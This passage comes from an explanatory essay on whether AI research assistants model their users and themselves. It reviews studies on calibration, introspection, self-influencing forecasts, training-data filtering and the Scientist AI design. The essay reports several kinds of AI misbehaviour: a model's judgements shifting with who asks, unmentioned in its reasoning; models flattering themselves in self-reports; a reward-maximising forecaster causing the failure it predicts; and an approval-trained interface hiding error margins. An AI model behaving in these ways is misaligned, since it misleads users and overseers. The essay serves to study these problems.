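These average effects are small, but a research assistant shouldn't judge a result differently because of who asked. Reading Claude's reasoning wouldn't reveal the problem, since Claude mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1 percent of trials. Zhong and colleagues don't know why the effects arise, and they doubt that developers trained them in deliberately. The results show that information about identity influences the output, but not that Claude predicts what Askell or anyone else wants.

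### False beliefs and transparent bags

Psychologists tell children stories in which somebody is mistaken to test whether they can track what others believe. For example, a character puts an object away and leaves the room, and someone else moves it. The child has to work out where the character thinks it is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews attempts to test language models this way. For a study by Michal Kosinski, a research assistant wrote 40 new stories so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

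Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to these tests could make a model fail them. In one standard story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original tests but failed many of his altered versions, because it didn't account for how the changes affected the character's belief.

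GPT-3.5 may have learned how this type of story usually goes instead of how people form beliefs. Or it may have had too little information about transparent bags, which, as the review points out, such models have never seen. In that case, the failure would come from a poor understanding of transparent plastic, and its model of people might be fine.

Models that reason at length before answering are less easily misled by changes to a theory-of-mind problem. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) attributes many of their remaining failures to unreliable search for the solution rather than a missing ability. In one altered problem, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and said a character held the mistaken belief he would have held in the usual version. The paper argues that the alteration is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene.

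These tests concern characters in stories, while an assistant has to anticipate the person it is working with. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) proposes having the model write the user's next message as well as its own reply. If an assistant has useful information about the chemist, that next message should contain a question she might really ask after reading the explanation.

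### How much shallow correlations can do

All of this evidence may reflect shallow correlations, such as certain words going with certain kinds of user. Nobody has ruled this out for the probes that Garg examined. The objection is weaker against Holmov's experiment, because changing the stored guess changed the output while the text stayed the same. The guess could still come from a crude association between vocabulary and education. But it would still be information about the user that could help the assistant choose an explanation, just as a teacher can choose one by judging a pupil's level from her vocabulary.

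Shallow information about people fails when someone doesn't fit the usual pattern. An assistant that associates the term "confidence interval" with statisticians will often choose the right explanation, but not for a chemist who copied the term from a colleague's email. The claim that training gives assistants information about people still holds, since even crude associations count as information. Cotra's claim that a scientist model would know its overseers as well as a student knows a professor requires much deeper knowledge, and the failures on altered stories suggest that at least some models don't understand people that well.

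Crude information about people may be more useful for pleasing them than for helping them. A hurried reviewer often relies on familiar signs of quality, and an assistant can learn those signs from thousands of other reviews. Knowing them is much less useful for helping someone like Schwartz, whose conventions were unusual.

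## Why a research assistant also comes to model itself

Some research tasks seem to require information about the assistant doing them. A self-model is information inside an AI system about what it is, what it can do, how it was trained and what effects its outputs have. Like a model of a person, it doesn't imply that the system has feelings or is conscious. Different tasks need different parts of this information, and a source outside the system can sometimes supply it instead.

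| What the system needs to know | Research task | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do, and how sure it should be | Deciding when to ask for help | A table of past success rates |
| What it has done in this project | Writing an accurate methods section | A log kept by ordinary software |
| What its outputs will cause | Forecasting for people who read the forecasts | Treating each forecast as if it came from outside |
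| What kind of system it is | Machine-learning research | Measurements of other AI systems |

A system can make true statements about itself with very little self-knowledge. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may call itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, because its developers trained it to, without inspecting itself. A model that predicts it will fail at a hard proof may know only that AI systems generally fail at such proofs. To find out whether it has information about itself in particular, researchers have to compare its predictions with those of someone who knows only about AI in general.

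### Knowing when to ask for help

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered language models nine programming contracts in a row. A model gained a dollar for each success, lost a dollar for each failure, and could decline any contract. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. Accepting only the contracts it would complete successfully would have earned a model an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

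Every model remained overconfident, even with its earlier failures in context. But Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. The problem was the models' estimates, since their choices were approximately rational given those estimates.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 harder software tasks. After one agent wrote a fix, another agent running the same model inspected the fix and estimated the chance that it worked.

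| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If a success is worth +1 and a failure −1, as in the hydrologist's case, a 73 percent chance makes a task worth 0.46 on average. At the real rate of 35 percent it is worth −0.30, so the agent should have asked for help. In *Blind Spots* (2026), newer models estimated their chances on command-line tasks before starting, and all of them were also too optimistic, by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

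A calibration table can correct this kind of error from outside the agent. Developers record how often the agent succeeds at each stated level of confidence, and ordinary software replaces the stated number with the recorded success rate. When Kaddour's team applied a statistical version of this method to GPT-5.2-Codex, the typical gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to 1.

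However, the correction doesn't help distinguish successful fixes from failed ones. Given one of each, GPT-5.2-Codex gave the successful fix the higher estimate only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After correction, nearly every fix gets an estimated chance of success of about 35 percent, so a laboratory would need to check them all, with no indication of which to check first.

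Another model may be able to help an assistant predict whether its answers will be correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether Llama-3-70B would answer exam questions correctly. Llama's own predictions were right 77.6 percent of the time, and those of the unrelated Qwen2.5-72B were right 78.2 percent of the time. A predictor trained on the past results of eight models also worked on models that weren't in its training data.

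A model does have some private information about whether it will succeed, though. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's success from its own internal states and from those of other models. When one model got a question right and another got it wrong, using the model's own states gave an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions and none on mathematics. That makes sense if a model's internal states reflect whether it has stored a particular fact, while any model can tell how difficult a mathematics problem is by reading it.

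Training can also put better self-assessment into the agent. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small agent state its confidence $c$ at every step of a task and rewarded it with

$$1 - (c - Y)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. When the real chance of success is $p$, the average reward is highest at $c = p$, so honesty pays. In a simulated household, calibration error fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Most of what it learned was therefore the sort of thing a record of past results could hold.

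### Recording what it did

Claude dropped a source of uncertainty and smoothed Schwartz's curve, and an accurate methods section would have had to include both changes. An agent remembers a project largely through text that software feeds back into the model, and that text may be incomplete. Ordinary software can log every command, file version and abandoned run. The log would show the altered curve whether or not Claude mentioned it, and a person or another model could write the methods section from it.

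A model doesn't seem especially good at interpreting its own record. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved on nine tests, such as how often they gave up a correct answer when a user objected. They then showed models their own past results and asked them to predict how they would behave under other conditions. The predictions correlated at 0.19 with the models' actual behaviour, while those of a separate model given the same results reached 0.28. These results weren't laboratory logs, but they suggest that the useful information is in the record rather than in any special insight a model has into itself.

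A log doesn't contain reasons, and a model's own account of its reasons is hard to trust. In one of Lindsey's experiments, researchers inserted the word "bread" into Claude's previous answer, where it made no sense, and asked about it. Claude called it an accident. When they also added the internal pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations from before the answer, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude's explanation depended on its earlier internal state, as a memory of an intention would, but the researchers had planted the intention.

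### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast that a project will fail can affect the outcome, since the project may lose its funding as a result. Let $f(p)$ be the probability of an event once people have read the forecast $p$. The forecast is self-consistent if $f(p) = p$.

Suppose a funder supports a project only if the assistant gives it at least a 50 percent chance of success. The project has an 80 percent chance with the money and a 10 percent chance without it. Suppose also that a town builds a flood barrier only if the assistant puts the chance of serious damage at 50 percent or more. The chance of damage is 20 percent with the barrier and 70 percent without it.

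| Forecast announced | Project's real chance of success | Real chance of flood damage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 70% |
| 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 70% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% |

The project has two self-consistent forecasts, 10 percent and 80 percent. No forecast for the flood is self-consistent, because any forecast below 50 percent makes the chance of a flood 70 percent, and any higher forecast makes it 20 percent.

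The flood has no self-consistent forecast because the town's response jumps at 50 percent. According to Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, economists showed in 1954 that a self-consistent forecast always exists if people respond smoothly. If the town's precautions grew with the forecast so that $f(p) = 0.7 - 0.5p$, a forecast of about 46.7 percent would be self-consistent. A smooth response can also allow several self-consistent forecasts. In Heitzig's example, a founder and her investors read a forecast for her startup, and forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each come true if announced.

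Training can lead a system to choose the wrong forecast. Under the reward Hathidara used, a forecast of 80 percent for the project scores 0.84 on average and a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.91, because near-certain failure is easier to predict. A system that maximised its reward would announce 10 percent and make the project likely to fail, and its forecasting record would look excellent. According to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent. For the town with the smooth response, that forecast is 47.5 percent, which makes the real chance 46.25 percent, a harmless difference, though it may not be harmless in other cases.

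The loop disappears if the system treats the forecast as an outside intervention. It then answers questions such as "If someone announced 80 percent, how likely would the project be to succeed?" The answer is 80 percent, and it would be 10 percent if the announcement were 10 percent. Each question has one right answer, even for the flood, and the system never has to predict what it will say. Scientist AI, a goal-free predictor proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, follows a rule of this kind in training.

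Heitzig notes that the choice of what to announce passes to the person or software that selects the report. For the flood, the selector could publish both conditional forecasts, 70 percent without a barrier and 20 percent with one. Heitzig would have the system report a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule. One version of his rule gives the founder the whole range from 10 to 90 percent, which leaves the system no choice to abuse but doesn't tell her much.

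The system could also forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a simulation that trained a forecaster only on occasions when its answer stayed hidden. Suppose a company would earn 25 if nobody saw the forecast, but 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the predicted amount if the forecast were public. The forecaster learns to predict 25, and the company earns 32.5 when that forecast is published. Only a published forecast of 43.75 would have matched the company's earnings.

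Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because the person asking will read it. That objection seems right for the founder, but it matters less for a warning, because *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the answer to prove false. The town therefore needs a forecast like "70 percent if nobody acts."

A system that treats its forecast as an intervention doesn't need to predict itself, but it still needs a model of people to predict what funders and town councils will do.

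### What a model can report about itself

A machine-learning researcher may want to know which habits a model picked up in training, and the easiest way to find out would be to ask it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment by Betley and colleagues, training models on examples of a habit without ever describing it, then asking questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" With a very small change to each model, the answers matched the habit 100 percent of the time for risky choices, 85 percent for writing insecure code, and 56 to 66 percent for a game of steering someone into saying a secret word.

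General knowledge about AI can't easily explain those answers, since most AI systems don't have these habits. But the self-model involved may be very limited. Adding a single fixed pattern to the activations reproduced nearly all of the effect, so whatever makes a model choose gambles may simply make it say "risk" too. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a stricter test by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to weigh the features of a choice by randomly generated amounts. The models accurately reported those weights, which nobody could have guessed from general knowledge.

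Models do much worse when the question doesn't point to the habit. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models with planted habits general questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. Models from the Qwen3 family described the habit less than 10 percent of the time, whatever their size. With an add-on trained using other models whose habits were known, the largest Qwen3 model described its habit 77.3 percent of the time. The information was therefore in the network but rarely appeared in its ordinary answers. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) found that when the add-on missed a habit, it consistently reported a wrong one.

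A model's descriptions of its own behaviour seem to come mostly from general knowledge when nobody planted that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar compared several ways of predicting how a model would behave on their tests.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the test | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
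| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The only reliable effect of asking a model about itself was that it gave a more flattering answer. On tests of harmful behaviour, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The study did not detect that the largest models were any better at identifying which tendencies were their own. Training a model on its own record helped in narrow cases, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the model's description of itself partly matched how it had behaved before the training.

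Anthropic's introspection experiments, which Lindsey first released in 2025, tested whether Claude could notice a change to its own activations. The researchers recorded the activation pattern for a word such as "dust" and added it to Claude's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, Claude had to report the injection before mentioning the word, and then name the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best setting, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. When the question didn't explain the set-up, only 2 of 50 answers looked like successes.

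The ability depends heavily on training and wording. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), one open model detected 10.8 percent of injections. When researchers removed the internal pattern that makes it refuse requests, it detected 63.8 percent, but false alarms also rose from zero to 7.3 percent. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised another model's sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 percent by giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.

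A model can't detect an injection from general knowledge about AI, since the text contains no sign of it. But Singh and colleagues doubt that models recognise it as an injection. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had passed the original test often reported injected thoughts here too, and they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart when offered both as answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly concludes that models notice something odd but largely make up what it was, with "apple" a common wrong guess. Noticing something odd gives a model some information about its internal state, but that would be of little use in explaining why an assistant smoothed a curve.

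### When the subject is AI

An assistant that researches why language models mislead their testers has to learn how developers train, test and correct systems like itself. It needs no self-model for some other machine-learning research, such as making code run faster or testing ten training settings, because the code and the resulting numbers are enough.

As Cotra argued, the assistant can then use that knowledge to work out its own situation. It doesn't need private access to its own workings to do so. Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie, which wouldn't model AI minds, couldn't do this research.

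A laboratory could have the assistant study other models and never ask it about itself. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that this would be good science, because other models' measured behaviour was the best predictor in their comparison. For the same reason, the assistant would still learn about itself by studying other models, and it would learn more the more closely they resembled it.

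## Designs that keep the science apart from the people

Developers who want scientific help from AI that doesn't model people have several options. They can build a program that learns only from measurements or formal problems, such as AlphaFold, train a general model but withhold anything that would teach it about people, or connect a science-only core to a separate interface that deals with users. Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal, would instead be a single system that learns about people as well as science, but its training would never reward it for pleasing them.

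| | Measurements or formal problems | General model without data on people | Science-only core with an interface | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Protein structures, genomes, checkable proofs | Filtered text or simulated worlds | Core: measurements. Interface: human text | Measurements, and human statements with their sources |
| Who turns an aim into a task | Researchers, sometimes with a language model | Researchers | The interface | Researchers or added software |
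| Who explains the output | Researchers | Researchers | The interface | A component that proposes reasons, though not for a particular reader |
| Where human models remain | In the users and translators | In whatever the filter misses | In the interface, and in the core if feedback reaches it | In the central predictor |
| What is lost | Tasks that depend on people | Probably much of the ability to follow instructions | Tasks that mix science with human wishes | Acting on a request without added software |

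### Proteins, genomes and proofs

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known protein structures. A biologist gives it an amino-acid sequence and gets back a shape, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each part. The score doesn't depend on who the user is. The biologist decides beforehand which protein matters, and afterwards whether a dent in its surface would make a good drug target. These decisions can stay with her because AlphaFold's task is always to predict a shape from a sequence.

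Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its partners, learned from the genomes of more than 100,000 organisms by predicting the next letter of DNA, much as a language model predicts the next token. Geneticists can use it to judge a mutation by comparing two probabilities:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{mutated sequence}) - \log P(\text{normal sequence}).$$

A strongly negative $\Delta$ suggests that the mutation damages something evolution has preserved. Before Evo 2 can help with a patient's question, such as "Am I in danger?", someone has to turn it into two DNA sequences, and a doctor then has to turn the result into advice. The training data included human genomes, so Evo 2 has information about human bodies but none about what people believe or want.

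AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, proves theorems in Lean. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. It learned mainly by attempting proofs and having Lean's kernel check them, but it started out as a pretrained language model, so its training exposed it to more information about people than AlphaFold's did. It also needed far more practice problems than existed in Lean, so a second language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into formal statements. People translated the Olympiad problems by hand.

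Translation errors matter much less in training than in use. AlphaProof can learn from proving or refuting a mistranslated problem, but when a mathematician wants an answer to her own question, the formal statement has to match what she meant.

Suppose she wants a proof that subtracting $b$ from $a$ and then adding $b$ back gives $a$. If the translator declares $a$ and $b$ to be natural numbers, the statement is false in Lean, where subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $2 - 3 = 0$ and $2 - 3 + 3 = 3$. A prover could correctly refute the statement, and the mathematician would be baffled. A mistake that makes a statement trivially provable is harder to notice. If the translator accidentally writes conditions that nothing can satisfy, every conclusion follows from them. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof because there are no such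 primes.

The kernel accepts both proofs. To catch such mistakes, the mathematician can test the statement on cases where she knows the answer, or ask a second translator to turn it back into English without seeing the original. Either check takes much less work than reading a long proof.

A formal statement separates the science from the people unusually well, because it contains everything the prover needs while revealing almost nothing about who is asking. It also leaves out why anyone would care about the result. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem allows an outside force, while Buckmaster and Alpöge's later one doesn't. Mathematicians care a great deal about that difference, but the kernel checks only whether each proof is correct.

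Few questions outside mathematics can be stated completely in formal terms, though a laboratory measurement can sometimes check an answer in place of a proof checker's kernel. Narrow systems like these work very well where people have already found a question with a fixed form and an impartial test. Finding such questions is a large part of research, and people still do it.

### Filtering out a subject

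A general model could do more kinds of work than AlphaFold. To build one that doesn't model people, developers would have to remove people from its training data. Recent experiments show how well removing other subjects works.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep language models from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. They listed suspicious terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the text used for most of the training. A gentler version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

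The filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models scored no better than chance on the dangerous topics when they had to judge each answer separately. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. Even when the team then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the missing material, the models resisted learning it far better than those whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

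Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from a model's training data while trying to keep biology. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a fragment that helps a model learn the removed subject. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from the few French sentences quoted in its English training documents. In one version, the model could read the medical words but wasn't trained to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced them.

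Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering much larger models.

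Rathi and Radford also found that their token-filtered models, which knew almost nothing about medicine, learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. So a science-only AI might learn to refuse questions about people without first learning much about people.

Evo 2's developers filtered biological data too, leaving out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants to make the model less useful for designing a dangerous virus. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work in which extra training on those genomes improved some of the abilities the filter was meant to limit. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so it is hard to tell how much protection the filter gave.

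Other researchers use the unwanted data. One method, described in the same paper, steers knowledge of a subject into a small set of parameters that developers can later remove. They can then give trusted users the full model and everyone else the model without that knowledge. *DETER* (2026) tests whether developers can use the excluded material during pretraining to make a subject harder for a model to learn later. Both methods would need examples of the unwanted subject that developers can distinguish from everything else.

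### Why people are harder to remove

Viruses and diseases have their own vocabulary and most documents never mention them, but nearly everything people write contains information about people. In the sentence "Surprisingly, the yield fell when we added more catalyst," a filter could blank out "surprisingly" and "we", which reveal what the chemists expected and that they worked together. But the rest of the sentence still shows that somebody thought a fall in yield was worth reporting. A model trained on millions of such sentences would learn a good deal about what interests chemists.

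O'Brien and colleagues found a small example of this in their own test. Always choosing the longest answer got 46 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. People who write exam questions tend to make the correct answer longer. A model could learn this pattern from geology exams, which a filter for dangerous biology would not remove.

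O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents. It has been much less successful with general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. Knowledge of people includes both. The names of AI researchers and the details of how laboratories test their models are precise enough to filter, but a sense of what a tired reader will accept is not. The realistic aim is therefore to remove some facts about people, perhaps including the ones a system could most easily use against its overseers. Cotra's warning that a capable model could reconstruct its situation from less obvious clues still applies.

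Developers would also struggle to tell whether they had succeeded. Rathi and Radford could test their models' medical knowledge with an exam, but there is no comparable exam for knowledge of people. Models can pass or fail the existing theory-of-mind tests for reasons that have little to do with what they know about people.

Even a successful filter controls only what a model learns in training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about the biology that had been filtered out. Likewise, a model that learned nothing about chemists in training could still read a chemist's emails and use what it found there, although it might understand less of them than a model trained on novels and quarrels. Developers would therefore also need to control what the model reads after training.

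The opposite approach is to create data without people in it. Text from a language model won't work, because it carries over what that model learned from human writing. Rewriting human text can also have surprising effects. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model fill documents about biological threats with false information, then added them to the training data. The false documents didn't help, and further training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. The team suspects that the rewritten text still taught the models to recognise biological ideas, which helped them guess.

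Training a model on simulations, as with the General Physics Transformer, which learned from simulated fluids and shock waves, leaves developers hardly anything to filter out. But such a model has no language, so a researcher has to enter the starting conditions as numbers and interpret the numbers it returns. If the simulator gets turbulence wrong, the model learns the same error. Simulated worlds with language and other agents would be more useful, but a model trained in them would learn to reason about the agents' minds, which the developers were trying to avoid.

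### A science-only core with an interface

Someone has to supply those numbers, and another AI system could do it. In this design, a core that has learned only about the science solves well-specified problems. A separate interface, which models people, writes the problems and explains the solutions.

Suppose the chemist whose additive turned out to be useless wants one that works:

1. She tells the interface, "Find me something better." It reads her notes and asks whether she cares more about yield or speed. She wants yield, measured in a way that a breakdown product can't distort.
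2. The interface writes a problem for the core. From a list of 5,000 compounds that she can buy, find the ten with the highest expected yield at temperatures below 80 °C.
3. The core has learned from measured and simulated reactions. It returns ten compounds, each with a predicted yield, a margin of error and the chemical features behind the prediction.
4. The interface explains the list to the chemist in terms of reactions and to the statistician in terms of intervals.
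5. The chemist tests some of the compounds, and the interface sends the measured yields back to the core.

| What crosses | Direction | What it can reveal about people |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success, temperature limit, list of compounds | To the core | What the laboratory values and can afford |
| Measured yields | To the core | Which compounds she chose to test |
| Her ratings and choices, if developers allow it | To the core | What she finds convincing |
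| Compounds, predictions, margins of error, chemical reasons | To the interface | Very little, unless ratings have trained the core |

Ratings do the most to undermine this separation. Suppose the core can suggest a familiar-looking compound with a yield of 70 percent or a strange one with a yield of 80 percent, and chemists choose the familiar one six times out of ten. If developers reward the core whenever a chemist takes its suggestion, the familiar compound earns 0.6 on average and the strange one 0.4. The core will learn to suggest what looks familiar to chemists, and will then contain a small evaluator model. If developers reward the measured yield instead, the strange compound earns 0.8 and the familiar one 0.7.

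Sending back only measurements is therefore a good rule, but the chemist's taste still affects what the core learns, even though the core can't predict it. If she tests only compounds that look familiar, the core gets no data about strange ones, and its predictions about them stay poor. The laboratory could test a few compounds from the list at random, because a random choice reveals nothing about the person who made it.

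The risk of manipulation moves to the interface, which models the chemist and chooses every word she reads. If its developers train it on her approval, it might present two exciting compounds and leave out their wide margins of error. It could also send the core a slightly easier question than the one she had in mind. Separation does help an auditor, who can compare the interface's account with the core's original list. The core's training hasn't shaped that list to please its reader. The auditor could also give the same list to a second interface and look for differences between the two accounts. But these checks work only if she can read the core's output, and she couldn't read a very long formal proof.

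A more serious objection is that the interface needs a lot of chemical knowledge. It can't ask about breakdown products unless it has learned that they might matter. If developers use a leading language model as the interface, they have a system that combines knowledge of people and science, which is what they were trying to avoid. The design makes most sense when the core is much better at the science than the interface is. A fairly weak language model can then make a very strong core useful without giving the core knowledge of people.

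AlphaProof and its translators come closest to this arrangement. ToM-SWE's separate user-modelling agent and Kim and Lee's translator suggest that dividing the work can improve results. But all the parts in those experiments were language models trained on human text, so they don't show how well an interface would work with a core trained without it.

Some tasks can't be divided like this. A planner designing a bus network needs to know at every step where people want to go, and an epidemiologist needs to predict who will stay at home. The interface could send tables of human behaviour to the core, but then the core would be learning about people again.

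### Scientist AI: telling facts from claims

*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, describes a model meant to capture the causes of everything we observe, "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior". Scientist AI therefore doesn't try to keep information about people out. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in Montreal in 2025. The fullest account of the design is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues.

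The central part, the Predictor, receives a statement that is either true or false and returns the probability that it is true. Before training, software sorts every record in the data into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems count as factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that somebody said something, with the source, place and date. For example, the record that Ptolemy wrote "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is true, even though the sentence he wrote is false.

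The Predictor has to account for people's statements, and one possible explanation is that they are true. Suppose the additive has a 10 percent chance of working. A laboratory would report success 90 percent of the time if the additive worked, and 30 percent of the time if it didn't, because chemists prefer to report positive results.

| Evidence | Chance that the additive works | Chance that another independent laboratory would report success |
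|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 36% |
| One report of success | 25% | 45% |
| Two independent reports | 50% | 60% |
| Two reports, the second copied from the first | 25% | 45% |

A language model trained to continue scientific text learns something like the last column. The Predictor should give the middle column for questions about the additive and the last column for questions about laboratories. To get either right, it needs information about how often chemists exaggerate and who copies from whom, so it models people as sources. Bengio and colleagues also expect it to estimate people's intentions and beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. They argue that it should keep everything needed to predict the next word of a text, so it could hold as much information about people as a language model does.

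A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might be relevant to a question. For the additive, it might propose "The additive breaks down into a compound that absorbs at the product's wavelength." Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 70 percent. If the statement is true, the additive has a 5 percent chance of working, and if it is false, a 40 percent chance. The combined answer is $0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.155$, or about 16 percent. The researcher can see the proposed statement and its probability as well as the answer.

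Whenever someone has claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposals. Otherwise the Predictor might never learn to distinguish "X is true" from "people say X". Bengio and colleagues hope this will produce the honest translator of the SmartVault example instead of the human simulator. They accept that it solves only part of that problem, since the Predictor could have information that it never expresses in words.

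Fornasiere and colleagues say the Explainer can propose misleading arguments without doing much harm, because the Predictor judges each statement. But neither part adapts its wording to the reader. The statistician would get the same sentence about wavelengths as the chemist, so somebody else would have to explain it to the statistician.

### Training that ignores consequences

The Predictor's knowledge of people would be dangerous if training rewarded it for using that knowledge to influence them. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariance, which means that no part of the training signal depends on what the Predictor's answers cause. Training compares the Predictor only with a fixed dataset. Developers can't reward an answer because a user liked it, or keep the version of the Predictor whose forecasts turned out best after release.

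The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, when asked. It treats the announcement of an answer as an outside intervention, as with other forecasts that can affect what they predict. LawZero distinguishes between predicting an outcome and being rewarded for bringing it about.

The formal definition involves swapping the labels on possible futures that share the same past and were equally likely beforehand. Training is consequence-invariant if making the swap before a training step has the same effect as making it afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, forecasts affect whether a number moves up or down, and the two directions start out as mirror images. A Predictor with the same symmetry can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because the mirror image of that behaviour steers it towards −5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which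 is its own mirror image, so the definition rules out many kinds of steering but not all.

Developers may record what happened after a release and include it in the data for a new Predictor, as long as it doesn't affect the old one's training. The new version would then learn how people reacted to its predecessor. This information spoils a science-only core, but here it is supposed to improve predictions without making approval a goal.

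### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, ordinary software asks the Predictor how likely some harmful event would be if the answer went out, and how likely it would be if nothing did. People choose the event in advance. Let $H$ be the event, $q$ the answer and $c$ the context. The software calculates

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release nothing}),$$

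where $Q$ is the Predictor's probability and $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It counts a negative result as zero and withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether three steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent, then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this number would cause harm. If the chance of harm would otherwise have been 1 percent, $\Delta$ is about 3.7. This is above the example's threshold of 0.1, so the user gets a symbol that means "no prediction".

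The scale magnifies changes in small risks. An answer that raises a risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 has a $\Delta$ of 2.3, while one that raises it from 50 to 52 percent has a $\Delta$ of only 0.08, even though the second adds about 22 times as much probability of harm. A threshold of 0.1 would block the first answer and release the second. That may be reasonable for catastrophes, which should start out rare, but it would be a poor rule for everyday harms.

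To make these estimates, the Predictor has to model people as recipients, predicting who would ask about the toxin, what they would do with the answer and whether they could have managed without it. Fornasiere and colleagues would also limit the public to questions about facts. If users could ask how agents behave, someone could get dangerous instructions by asking what an expert chemist would do.

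That restriction would make Scientist AI bad at interpreting vague requests. "Clean up the outliers" is neither true nor false, so the Predictor can't assign it a probability. Software could instead query the Predictor for the probability that the hydrologist wants only the faulty readings removed. The Predictor's estimate may be very good, but the public version might have to refuse the query because it is about what a person wants. A research assistant would need extra software with permission to make such queries and act on the results. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that their safety result covers agents built this way.

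### What the safety result assumes

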